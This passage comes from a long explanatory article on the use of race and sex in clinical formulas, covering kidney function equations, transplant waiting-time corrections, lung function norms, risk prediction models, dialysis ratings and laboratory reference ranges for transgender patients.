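An estimate that is too low brings an earlier diagnosis and an earlier place on the transplant list, but it can deprive a patient of a useful drug. Under US labelling, doctors should not give metformin, a common diabetes medicine, to anyone with an eGFR below 30. A Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 2.6 had an eGFR of 31.9 under the 2009 equation and has 29.1 under the new one, so he could no longer take the drug. A non-Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 2.5 goes from 28.9 to 30.5, so if he already takes metformin, his doctor could now let him stay on it. If his true rate is below 30, staying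 on it exposes him to a risk that the old equation would have prevented. Hsu and colleagues list other decisions that a difference of this size can change, including when to start dialysis and whether to withhold a scan that uses contrast dye.

Doctors still use the 1976 Cockcroft–Gault formula to dose some cancer drugs. It uses age, weight, creatinine and sex but not race, so removing race from these equations did not affect those doses. Cockcroft and Gault developed the formula from data on 249 hospitalised Canadian men and suggested multiplying the result by 0.85 for women.

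Most of the people whose diagnosis changed were not Black. The developers estimated that the refitted equation would add about 600,000 Black adults to the count of Americans with chronic kidney disease and remove about three million non-Black adults. Deleting race from the old equation without refitting it would have left non-Black patients' diagnoses unchanged and changed more Black patients' diagnoses than refitting did. The NHS's *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* summarises a study of 9,522 Black adults in which deletion raised the prevalence of the disease from 14.9% to 18.4% and could move 29.1% of those who already had it to a more severe stage.

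European laboratories have made a different choice. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of tests for people with diabetes, their federation still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black people, on the grounds that fewer Black people live in Europe. This keeps the equation accurate for the majority. In American data, this version has the largest error for Black patients, but it is doubtful that those figures apply in Europe, because the race adjustment has performed poorly there.

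### A better blood test

Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter from the blood, and its level depends much less on muscle. In Hsu and colleagues' study, levels differed by only 0.03% between Black and non-Black participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR. A formula using cystatin C was off by a median of about 0.3 units in both groups, and adding race or ancestry did not improve it, so the better measurement made race unnecessary as a proxy.

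Combining cystatin C with creatinine is more accurate for individuals than using creatinine alone, because the two tests have partly different sources of error. Cystatin C alone is no more accurate than creatinine, as the table shows. The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm a doubtful result. Hsu and colleagues name cost and the standardisation of laboratory methods as obstacles, and expect the price to fall as more hospitals adopt the test.

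A more accurate kidney function test may not make transplant waiting times more equal. Medical Xpress' *How might eliminating race-based adjustments in estimates of kidney function affect kidney transplant waitlisting?* (2022) reports a study led by Dr Ku of how much waiting time patients could build up before dialysis. The times for Black patients and other patients were more similar under the new creatinine equation than under one based on cystatin C, the more accurate test. Ku regards the finding as preliminary, but it means hospitals may have to choose between the formula that best estimates kidney function and the one that makes access to transplants most equal.

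### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant list, banned formulas that include race from 27 July 2022. The ban did nothing for people whose wait had already started late. A second policy, set out in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022), took effect on 5 January 2023. It gave hospitals until 3 January 2024 to search the records of everyone on their lists. If a Black candidate once had an eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term, the network moved the start of the wait back to that date. (Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a press release, wrongly places the announcement in December 2023.)

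HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* describes a national evaluation published in March 2026 by physician Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The team studied 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, of whom 56,344 were Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections to their waiting time, gaining a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. Of these candidates, 7,484 received a kidney during the study.

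Nobody could assign the policy at random, so the researchers used an interrupted time series. They fitted a trend to transplant rates before January 2023 and looked for a jump when the policy began and a change of slope afterwards. Among Black candidates, the rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate among everyone else showed no statistically significant change.

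The rate then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate for other candidates fell by the same amount, which suggests a common cause. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella attributes the levelling-off for Black candidates to the policy having made up for a historical disadvantage, which may be part of the explanation.

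In a commentary on the study, L. Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. The data support a weaker conclusion, that Black candidates' gain probably did not come entirely from transplants other candidates would have received. The study had about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate, so if the supply of kidneys had stayed the same and the whole gain had come from the others, their transplant rate would have dropped by about 2.4 per 1,000. The confidence interval for the change in their rate runs from a drop of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so a smaller loss remains possible. The total number of transplants was growing, which would have softened any loss.

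*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, helps to separate the effects of the corrections from those of other changes at the time. It compared Black and non-Black candidates with similar characteristics and found that the rate of transplants from deceased donors rose only for the Black candidates. Deaths on the waiting list fell, with no apparent difference by race.

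In *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, Li (2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it. The share of new Black candidates who qualified only by starting dialysis fell from 63% to 52%, as one would expect if the new formula let people qualify earlier. Their chance of receiving a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But the chance rose just as much for Asian candidates, whose results the old formula had never adjusted, from 18.0% to 21.3%. Li also notes that the two policies overlapped, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

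### Who got the corrections

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction, which surprised Khazanchi. The 21,119 corrections amount to 37% of the study's Black candidates, so the Inquirer's figure is presumably based on a larger group. Some candidates did not qualify because their kidney disease was discovered only when their kidneys failed. Others may have qualified but been unable to prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one hospital were eligible for a correction, but 104 of them lacked the old laboratory results that the policy required. Only 109 were credited with more waiting time. In Glasgow (2026), *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*, Jesse Schold, who studies transplant disparities, suggests that patients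 with better access to care probably had more old tests on file. If so, the policy did the least for patients whom the health system had neglected.

The remedy also depended on recorded race, the variable that the equation should not have used. Under OPTN's rule, a candidate was eligible only if the network's computer system listed them as Black or African American. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes a data file that the network supplied to help hospitals find these candidates. If hospitals had erased race from their records when they removed it from the equation, they could not have found the people whom the old equation had delayed.

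Even here, the transplant network's race field was a proxy for which result a doctor had used. Laboratories typically printed both results and left the choice to the clinic, and a patient lost waiting time if the doctor relied on the higher one. The race field is good evidence of that choice, but the two can differ. A patient whom a clinic treated as Black but the network lists under another race lost the same waiting time and cannot reclaim it under the rule.

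## When does removing race help, and when does it do harm?

In lung tests, race changes the standard that a patient's results are compared with, whereas in the kidney equation it changed an estimate that researchers could check by measuring kidney function directly. A patient blows into a spirometer as hard as possible, and the machine records how much air leaves the lungs in the first second (FEV1) and in the whole breath (forced vital capacity, or FVC). The dispute is about what results would be normal for that patient, not about the measurements themselves.

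Doctors usually report the result as a percentage of the predicted value, which is the average for healthy non-smokers of the same age, sex and height. They also use a lower limit of normal, the value that 95% of healthy people exceed. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published the GLI-2012 equations, which have separate norms for white, Black, North East Asian, South East Asian and other patients. Ten years later it used the same data to produce GLI-Global, a single set of norms that is in effect a weighted average of the groups. The American Thoracic Society has recommended GLI-Global since 2023.

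Suppose GLI-2012 predicts an FEV1 of 3.5 litres for a Black man and GLI-Global predicts 4.0 litres. If his measured FEV1 is 2.7 litres, that is 77% of the predicted value under GLI-2012 and 68% under GLI-Global. An American fire-service standard disqualifies anyone below 70%, so switching to GLI-Global would bar him from firefighting. If he is a veteran with lung disease from his service, the same change would raise his disability rating from 10% to 30%.

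In 2024, James Diao, Raj Manrai and colleagues estimated the scale of such changes using data on 369,077 people. If the whole United States adopted GLI-Global, 12.5 million people could gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. Findings of one type of impairment, in which the lungs hold or expel too little air but the airways are not blocked, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. About 754,000 Black adults would no longer meet the firefighting standard and 1.27 million white adults would newly meet it, though presumably most of them have never considered applying. Disability pay would rise by about $1.1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

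Yet the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. Their C statistics differed by about 0.01 at most. The C statistic is the probability that, for example, a person who goes on to die had a worse score than a person who does not. It depends only on how an equation ranks people, but a diagnosis depends on which side of a cut-off they fall. At the usual cut-off, GLI-Global detected more of the Black participants who had or later developed lung problems, but also flagged more who did not. Among white and Hispanic participants, it detected fewer who did and flagged fewer who did not.

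So the choice of equation depends partly on whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm, and partly on why healthy Black people in the reference data had smaller lung volumes on average. If polluted air had damaged the lungs of some people who seemed healthy, a separate norm for their group would treat the damage as normal. Harvard Medical School's *New analysis estimates the effects of race-neutral lung function testing* reports the team's view that race adjustment probably did hide disease in this way.

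### Are the newly abnormal patients ill?

If the new equations are right, Black patients whom they move from normal to abnormal should be less healthy than those who stay normal. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in repeated tests of 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Black patients who moved to abnormal lost 2.06% of their FEV1 a year, compared with 1.59% for those classified as normal by both equations and 1.89% for those classified as abnormal by both.

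The researchers conclude that the new classifications are accurate, but the data can't support that conclusion. Only 110 Black patients had their FEV1 reclassified, and the differences were not statistically significant. FVC did not follow the pattern, since reclassified patients lost 1.08% a year and those who stayed normal lost 1.16%. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died before a second test, and they call the findings preliminary.

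The evidence from children is similar. Chang, Burkle and colleagues (2025), in *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, analysed three studies with 1,533 children, counting an FEV1 below 90% of predicted as reduced. In one study, 4 of 22 Black children with asthma symptoms had reduced lung function under the race-specific equation, and 16 did under the race-neutral one. This increase doesn't settle which equation is better, because the race-neutral one lowers almost every Black child's percent-predicted FEV1, by about 13 percentage points, and so will flag more healthy children too. It is fairer to compare the reclassified children with those who stayed normal. Asthma symptoms were about twice as common among the reclassified children in that study, but the numbers were too small for statistical significance.

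The old equation affected which of these children had further testing. In the study, children with reduced lung function had a second test to see whether a drug that opens the airways improved their breathing. Of the 36 Black children who did not have this test, 16 would have qualified for it under the new equation.

The largest shift was at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, which treats many patients who can't afford care elsewhere. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, Russell, Han and colleagues (2026) reinterpreted the tests of 7,877 patients, 89% of them Black. Among Black patients, 34.2% of total lung volume tests changed from normal to abnormal.

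Removing race explains only part of that figure. The hospital's old norms for men dated from 1964 and came from a supposedly healthy sample in which many people smoked. The hospital had also applied a 12% correction for Black patients. The new norms for total lung volume come from white populations only, so they don't average across races as GLI-Global does. For FEV1, where the hospital did replace race-specific equations with race-neutral ones, 14.7% of Black patients were reclassified as abnormal. Russell and colleagues add that their study can't show whether the new readings detect disease better.

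Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that the history of lung equations is racist but opposes parts of the change to remove race from them. The normal range was already as wide as two litres in some age groups, and merging populations with different averages widens it further. Wallbanks argues that a wider range will lead doctors to miss more disease, when they already miss too much. White patients' scores can rise by up to 15 percentage points, making damaged lungs look healthy.

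If Y in the earlier example is lung capacity, averaging 20 in healthy members of group A and 16 in healthy members of group B, with a standard deviation of 4 in each, the lower limit of normal is about 13.4 for A and 9.4 for B. Pooling the groups gives a single limit of about 10.6, so doctors would miss more disease in group A, as Wallbanks fears, but find more in group B, whose limit has gone up. Wallbanks agrees that better detection in Black patients is right but asks whether it is worth losing sensitivity in white patients. In Vyas and colleagues' data, white patients who moved from abnormal to normal lost FEV1 no faster than those who had been normal all along. This is mildly reassuring, though again the differences were not significant.

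Evidence for race-specific norms also has a weakness. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues, 2025), a study of 9,147 patients in California, reports that 45% of the airway obstructions that the race-neutral equation found in Black patients were false. But the study used the race-specific equation as the benchmark, so any disagreement between the two counted as an error by the race-neutral one. More usefully, it found that race improved the fit of the equations but explained at most 4% of the variation in lung function. Whether the gain in accuracy was statistically significant depended on the test used.

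Wallbanks describes a better standard, which would compare patients' lung test results with their own results from between the ages of 20 and 30, when their lungs were at their best. Few patients have test results from that age.

### The case for keeping race

In recent years, more specialties and institutions have been dropping race from their clinical decision tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The economist Charles Manski believes this will harm patients of every race. His *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2021) sets out the full argument, which comes from decision theory. If a doctor knows the true risk for each kind of patient and chooses the best treatment for each, knowing more about the patients can't make the average result worse, and it makes the result better whenever the extra fact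 changes which treatment is best for some of them.

Suppose a drug gives 9 units of benefit to a patient who would otherwise fall ill and does 1 unit of harm, through side effects, to a patient who would have stayed well. For a patient with risk p, the drug's expected value is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1, so it is worth taking when the risk is above 10%. Suppose also that there are two equally large racial groups whose members look the same on every other variable, but the risk is 14% in one group and 8% in the other.

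A doctor who ignores race estimates every patient's risk at 11% and treats everyone, for an average gain of 0.1 units per patient. A doctor who uses race treats only the higher-risk group, whose members gain 0.4 units each, or 0.2 averaged across all patients. Ignoring race therefore halves the average benefit, and the loss falls on the lower-risk group, who are better off without the drug.

Among younger patients the two risks might be 11% and 5%. The doctor who ignores race estimates 8% for everyone and treats nobody, so this time the higher-risk group is worse off. Because each group is worse off in some cases, Manski thinks race-free assessment harms everyone. If the risks were 14% and 11%, both doctors would treat everyone and race would make no difference.

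Manski also answers four common objections. The first is that race is a social category, not a biological one. Manski replies that this doesn't affect its value for prediction. Doctors ask about breast cancer in a patient's mother and sisters without knowing how much of the family pattern comes from genes and how much from shared environment. The second objection is that nobody has shown that race causes the illness. Manski replies that a forecast needs only an association. The third is that race-based predictions worsen inequity. Manski responds that a doctor who does the best for each patient is already treating them fairly. The fourth is that some patients find the use of race offensive. Manski calls their fear of misuse understandable, given American history, but doesn't think it should stop efforts to make predictions more accurate.

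In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) extend the model to two periods, so that society can also act on the systemic causes of disease, and reach the same basic conclusions. They see race as an ordinary variable that doctors should use if it predicts illness. For Manski, this also means race could become superfluous if doctors knew enough about each patient's DNA and surroundings.

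Race can also be useful because medical records have faults. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black. A family history of bowel cancer normally signals a higher risk. White participants who reported one had 1.74 times the odds of developing the disease within ten years, but reporting one made no difference among Black participants.

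The researchers' main explanation is that family history is less reliably known and recorded for Black patients. Black participants were more likely to say they didn't know their family history, and less likely to report one even though they had more cancer. "No family history" is therefore less reassuring in a Black patient's record. A model without race as an input gives that answer the same weight for everyone, and in this study it underestimated Black participants' risk. When the researchers added race, Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the C statistic for Black participants rose from 0.608 to 0.611.

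In this case, removing race from the model could lead to fewer screening invitations for Black patients, who need them more. Zink and colleagues would prefer better records, but a doctor can't collect health histories from grandparents who have died.

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023), another frequently cited study, had more mixed results. Its models predicted whether bowel cancer would return after surgery in 4,230 Californians. Patients with a predicted risk above 5% would get closer follow-up.

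| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race | Net benefit, without race | Net benefit, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% | 65.7% | 67.5% |

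Without race as an input, the model missed a share of recurrences about four times as high in Hispanic patients as in white patients. Adding race narrowed that gap. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients.

But adding race also produced more false alarms in every minority group. The last two columns show how much of the greatest possible benefit each model achieved, taking both kinds of error into account. On that measure, Hispanic and Asian patients did slightly better with race in the model, and Black and white patients did slightly better without it. For Hispanic patients, giving everyone close follow-up scored 67.5%, higher than either model.

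Khor and colleagues also built a separate model for each group, which in theory uses the label most fully. Those models ranked patients less well than the race-free model did, especially in the smaller groups. Manski's theorem assumes that the risks are known, but researchers have to estimate them, and the study had only 490 Asian patients from which to do so.

### How much does race add?

Manski's argument shows that using race can improve a decision, but not by how much. In the drug example, a patient who takes the drug needlessly loses more the further their risk is below 10%. The loss is 0.2 units at a risk of 8%, but only 0.01 at 9.9%. Leaving out race therefore does little harm if most of the patients whose treatment it changes have risks close to 10%.

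Coots, Linn and colleagues found that pattern in diabetes screening (*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, 2024). They built two models from survey data on about 18,000 Americans, both using age and body mass index and one also using race. Without race, the model's risk estimates were far too low for Asian people and far too high for white people. Even so, 94% of people received the same advice from both models, and using race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. Race had ample room to improve the advice, since the models used only two other variables. Coots and colleagues present the 0.2% figure as an illustration, based on simple assumptions about costs and benefits. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, the researcher Soroush Saghafian describes a similar finding from work on breast cancer, lung cancer and heart disease. He says race helps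 prediction, but the benefit is "not as large as people think".

A gain this small might not justify the social harm of using race. Jones, a critic quoted in The EduLedger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*, argues that when doctors use race, they encourage people to believe that race is real and to use it more widely. This harm is hard to measure, so the argument is difficult to test, but it could hold even if race predicts well. Manski and Mullahy told the same outlet that doctors will need race only until they can measure what it stands for, such as exposure to pollution.

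*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends that decision tools take account of social and environmental factors instead of using race as a proxy for biology. Some tools have already made this change. Coots and colleagues describe how the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke, replaced race with an index of deprivation in the patient's postal district. The developers report that the estimates are accurate enough for Black patients.

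The change was still contentious because about 17 million fewer American adults would be eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs under PREVENT, and a larger proportion of Black than white adults would lose eligibility. But the older equations had overestimated risk for every racial group, so many of these people may not need the drugs.

Losing a treatment is not always a harm, and Coots and colleagues warn against judging a tool by how much care each group receives. In one dataset, 74% of Black people and 62% of white people had a lung cancer risk above 2%, the level at which screening does more good than harm. Screening both groups at the same rate would mean raising the threshold for Black people to about 2.6%, which would deny scans to some who would benefit.

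When a decision mainly affects the patient, the case for using race depends on how much it improves that patient's care after doctors have used the better variables they can realistically obtain. Race seems worth keeping for now in bowel cancer screening when family history records are poor, but it adds almost no benefit in the diabetes example.

### When the prediction decides who gets something

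Manski's proof assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect another's, which is roughly true of statins but false of donor organs. *Predictably unequal* makes a related distinction by calling predictions "polar" when everyone wants to be at the same end of the scale, as with a loan or a transplant. Using race to move someone down such a scale is ethically different from using it to help a patient decide about a drug.

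The American lung transplant list of 2020 shows how far such effects spread. Diao and colleagues calculated that GLI-Global would have changed the positions of 1,243 of the 1,399 candidates. For 611 of them, their own scores would have stayed the same, and they would have moved only because others did. Black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places on average, though that would have shortened their expected wait by only about four days. (The current system no longer uses spirometry to set priority.)

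A more accurate prediction can't determine who should come first on such a list. Basu (2023), in *Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities*, approaches this question through equality of opportunity, the principle that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they can't control. Basu treats race as a social category that is a proxy for such circumstances, including racism, and tests the consequences in simulations.

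Basu found that whether to include race depends on what the prediction is for. Models that diagnose an existing condition should include it, because leaving it out would increase inequity. A model that predicts survival with kidney failure should also include race if the aim is to find and help the people whom circumstances have made most vulnerable. But if a hospital gives kidneys to the patients likely to live longest with them, including race would count a group's past disadvantages against its members.

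The same race coefficient could therefore be fair in one programme and unfair in another. But applying Basu's rule requires knowing how much of a difference in survival comes from circumstances and how much from people's own choices, which hospital records rarely show.

Data from an unequal system can also make a model's risk estimates wrong. The American Heart Association has a score that predicts whether a patient admitted with heart failure will die in hospital, and some hospitals use it to decide who gets intensive care. Coots and colleagues report that Black patients in the original data died less often, so the score rates them as lower risk. One possible reason is that Black patients without good access to a cardiologist were less likely to be admitted to specialist care, and those who were admitted were healthier than average. In a hospital with many poor patients, using the score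 could then keep Black patients who need intensive care from getting it.

A similar problem affects models that predict what doctors will do. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared emergency department models with and without race. It warns that including race could make estimates too low for some groups. If doctors had been slower to admit those patients in the past, a model that predicted admissions perfectly would repeat the pattern. The paper suggests race may be more suitable for auditing such a model than for making its predictions.

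When a benefit is scarce, it is probably best to estimate need as accurately as possible and then decide openly who gets priority. Coots and colleagues say this about kidney transplants, where a biased estimate of kidney function can shorten a patient's wait but also lead to the wrong treatment in the meantime. Lung tests also support this approach, because a bias toward lower scores would help a veteran claiming disability pay but hurt an applicant to the fire service, and a bias toward higher scores would do the reverse.

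### Rating a dialysis centre

Race is also used in calculations for rating healthcare providers. Medicare rates dialysis centres on how many of their patients die. A fair rating has to allow for how ill the patients already were, so a formula uses their characteristics, which have included race and ethnicity, to estimate how many deaths to expect. In July 2025 Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one that centres complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure.

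Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation of how this could affect the ratings. Kalli Koukounas Green, Amal Trivedi and colleagues used data from 2017 to 2020 to rate 6,895 centres with and without race and ethnicity in the formula. With no change in care, removing race moved 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients into a better category, along with nearly 22% of the centres with the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one.

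The direction of the change suggests that the original formula predicted fewer deaths among Black patients than among otherwise similar white patients. Suppose 20 patients die at a centre where most patients are Black. If the formula with race predicts 16 deaths, the centre has 25% more deaths than predicted. If the formula without race predicts 19, the excess is only about 5%, and the centre looks close to average.

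Which rating is fairer depends on why the expected numbers of deaths differ. If Black dialysis patients tend to live longer for reasons unrelated to the centre, the formula should include race. Without it, a centre with many Black patients could provide poor care and still look average because its patients tend to live longer anyway. But if such centres have more deaths because of poverty that the formula doesn't measure, their old ratings were unfairly low, and removing race would have offset that error by adding a second one.

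In other settings, including race could instead hide poor care. If hospitals treat Black patients worse and more of them die as a result, a formula that includes race will count those deaths as expected, and the hospitals' ratings won't reflect them. Although a doctor choosing a drug can often ignore why race predicts an outcome, as Manski argues, a regulator can't, because a rating is meant to separate the effects of a provider's care from the risks its patients already had.

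The simulation used old data, and Medicare has not said how it will calculate future ratings. Green worries that a patient may choose a centre because its rating has improved, without knowing that only the formula changed. A regulator could avoid some of this problem by leaving race out of the formula and publishing death rates separately for each racial group at centres large enough to allow it. Readers could then see whether a centre's Black patients do worse than Black patients elsewhere. But Medicare would need to know patients' race, and the form no longer asks for it. Wallbanks similarly worries that clinics may stop recording race once the equation for lung tests doesn't need it.

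## Which sex should a formula use when record and body differ?

The kidney equation that American laboratories adopted in 2021 ignores race but still requires an entry for sex. In 2020, kidney specialists published the case of a 40-year-old woman whose eGFR seemed to have fallen suddenly, from between 100 and 112 over several years to 77 in April 2019. Yet her creatinine was 0.93 milligrams per decilitre, within its usual range of 0.90 to 1.03.

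The specialists discussed the result with her and learned that she was a transgender woman, assigned male at birth. For ten years she had taken oestradiol, the main form of oestrogen, and cyproterone, which blocks testosterone, but her electronic record didn't mention either drug. The hospital had recently changed her administrative gender from male to female. The laboratory's software used that field to choose the equation, so it had switched to the female version.

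The male version still gave 103. A 24-hour urine collection measured her creatinine clearance at 122 mL a minute. That test usually overstates filtration, because the kidneys also secrete some creatinine into the urine, but hardly by enough to make 77 plausible.

The 2009 equation reproduces the drop. At age 40, the age term is 0.755. With the male constants, the result is 141 × (0.93/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.755 = 102. With the female constants, it is 141 × (0.93/0.7)^−1.209 × 0.755 × 1.018 = 77.

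The factor of 1.018 raises a woman's result slightly, but the lower divisor reduces it by more. At any creatinine of 0.9 or more, switching from male to female cuts the result by a quarter, whereas deleting the old race term cut a Black patient's result by 14%. The 2021 equation has the same gap between the sexes, and gives this patient 106 with the male constants and 80 with the female ones.

The new entry in her record was correct, and staff needed it to address her properly. But changing it amounted to a flip test on a real patient, because the label changed while her creatinine stayed the same. Her doctors warned that such cases could lead to unnecessary and even invasive tests. They suggested that the software alert physicians when the gender in a record has recently changed.

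### Why the equation uses sex

Sex is a much better proxy for muscle than race is. *Sex- and age-specific associations between body composition markers and estimated glomerular filtration* reports a median fat-free mass of 21.4 kilograms per square metre of height in 2,104 men and 17.6 in 2,233 women. Three quarters of the men were above 19.8, and three quarters of the women were below 19.0. The gap between the medians is more than one and a half times the standard deviation within each sex, compared with a gap of one standard deviation in the earlier example of groups A and B.

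Men's median creatinine was 23% higher than women's, but their median cystatin C, the protein measured in the alternative kidney test, was only 6% higher. A creatinine equation that didn't adjust for sex or muscle would therefore probably give inaccurate estimates of kidney function for many men and women. The harder problem is deciding which sex to enter for patients whose muscle mass is no longer typical of their sex.

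### What sex stands for in different tests

Many transgender people take hormones to align their bodies with their gender identity. Testosterone adds muscle and reduces fat, while oestradiol with a testosterone blocker tends to do the reverse. Laboratories print a reference range beside each result to show what is typical of healthy people, and for some tests this range differs by sex. Irwig (2020), in *Which reference range should we use for transgender and gender diverse patients?*, explains that the range shown depends on whether the patient is entered as male or female, a field that is usually mandatory.

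Cheung, Lim and colleagues (2020) gave test-by-test advice in *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals*. They based most of it on physiology because nobody had studied the long-term safety of choosing one reference range over another.

| Test | What sex mainly stands for | Advice in 2020 for patients established on hormones |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | Testosterone level | Use the range for the patient's gender identity |
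| Creatinine and eGFR | Muscle mass | Use the version for the patient's gender identity |
| Ferritin, a measure of stored iron | Partly menstruation | Use the premenopausal range if the patient menstruates or is pregnant |
| Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) | Having a prostate, and testosterone level | No established cut-off; rely on history, examination and repeat tests |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | Heart size | Evidence insufficient; rely on symptoms, heart tracings and repeat tests |

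Haemoglobin is the clearest case. A 28-year-old non-binary patient taking testosterone had a level of 168 grams per litre. The laboratory flagged this as high because it used the female range, which ends at 155. The level was within the male range, which ends at 170, and Cheung and colleagues advised leaving the treatment unchanged. Haemoglobin reaches the male range within about six months of starting testosterone. Ramasamy (2024), in *Gender Reassignment and the Role of the Laboratory*, cites a study in which haemoglobin returned to the female range 17 weeks after people stopped. The right range therefore depends on when someone started or stopped treatment, and a field for gender identity doesn't record either date.

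A recorded sex of male or female is not enough to interpret a transgender woman's PSA level. She can still develop prostate cancer, because surgeons rarely remove the prostate when they remove the testes. But a PSA level that is normal for a man may be high for her, because blocking testosterone should lower PSA. Her doctor needs to know that she has a prostate and what hormones she takes.

The advice on troponin has since changed. In 2020 the team thought the male and female ranges reflected heart size and saw too little evidence to choose between them. One case was a transgender man with chest pain whose troponin was 24 nanograms per litre, above the female cut-off of 16 and below the male cut-off of 26. For *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin I Following Gender-Affirming Hormone Therapy in Transgender Adults* (2025), Cheung, Bretherton and colleagues followed 28 transgender women and 31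 transgender men through their first year on hormones. They also followed 93 cisgender adults, people whose gender identity matches their sex assigned at birth.

Median troponin fell from 1.5 to 0.7 in transgender women and rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in transgender men, although the researchers had expected no change. They now favour the range for the patient's gender identity, but only after 12 months of treatment. All the participants were healthy, and these medians are far below either cut-off, so the study can't show which cut-off would identify heart attacks more accurately.

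One patient may need the male range for one test and the female range for another, in which case a single entry in a sex field would not give the right range for both. *The Evolving Role of Pharmacists in Transgender Health Care* describes a study of 55 transgender women on hormones whose haemoglobin levels resembled those of cisgender women, while their creatinine levels resembled those of cisgender men.

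The choice makes no difference for most results. Krasowski, in *Impact of sex used for assignment of reference intervals*, counted results that were normal for one sex and abnormal for the other. These made up 13.2% of 970 creatinine results and 20.2% of 193 haemoglobin results among patients taking oestradiol, and 22.4% of 531 creatinine results and 40.8% of 120 haemoglobin results among those taking testosterone.

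### Which version of the kidney equation fits?

Creatinine clearly rises on testosterone, but the effect of oestradiol is smaller and less consistent. The National Academies' *Sex and Gender Identification and Implications for Disability Evaluation* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which creatinine rose by 0.15 milligrams per decilitre in transgender men after a year and did not change significantly in transgender women. In a study of young people, creatinine rose by 0.14 in the first year among the 194 taking testosterone and fell by 0.07 in six months among the 92 taking oestradiol. ADLM (2022), an association for laboratory medicine, announced that creatinine changed in healthy adults on testosterone but not in those on oestradiol.

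A rise in creatinine could mean more muscle or worse kidney function. Tienforti, Spagnolo and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function*, pooled 20 studies of 2,380 people taking testosterone. In the three studies that reported eGFR after a year, with 407 people, eGFR calculated with the female constants throughout had fallen by 17 units. Tienforti and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to increased muscle, because eGFR levelled off in the second year and blood urea nitrogen, another waste product that the kidneys filter, did not change significantly.

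In *Unveiling mechanisms underlying kidney function changes during sex hormone therapy*, van Eeghen, Pyle and colleagues (2025) measured GFR in 44 people before they started hormones and again three months later. In the 21 who took testosterone, fat-free mass rose by 9.7%, while measured GFR fell by 2.5%, which was not statistically significant. In the 23 who took oestradiol, fat-free mass hardly changed and measured GFR rose by 3.6%, so oestradiol may slightly improve filtration itself. The study was short, and none of the participants had kidney disease.

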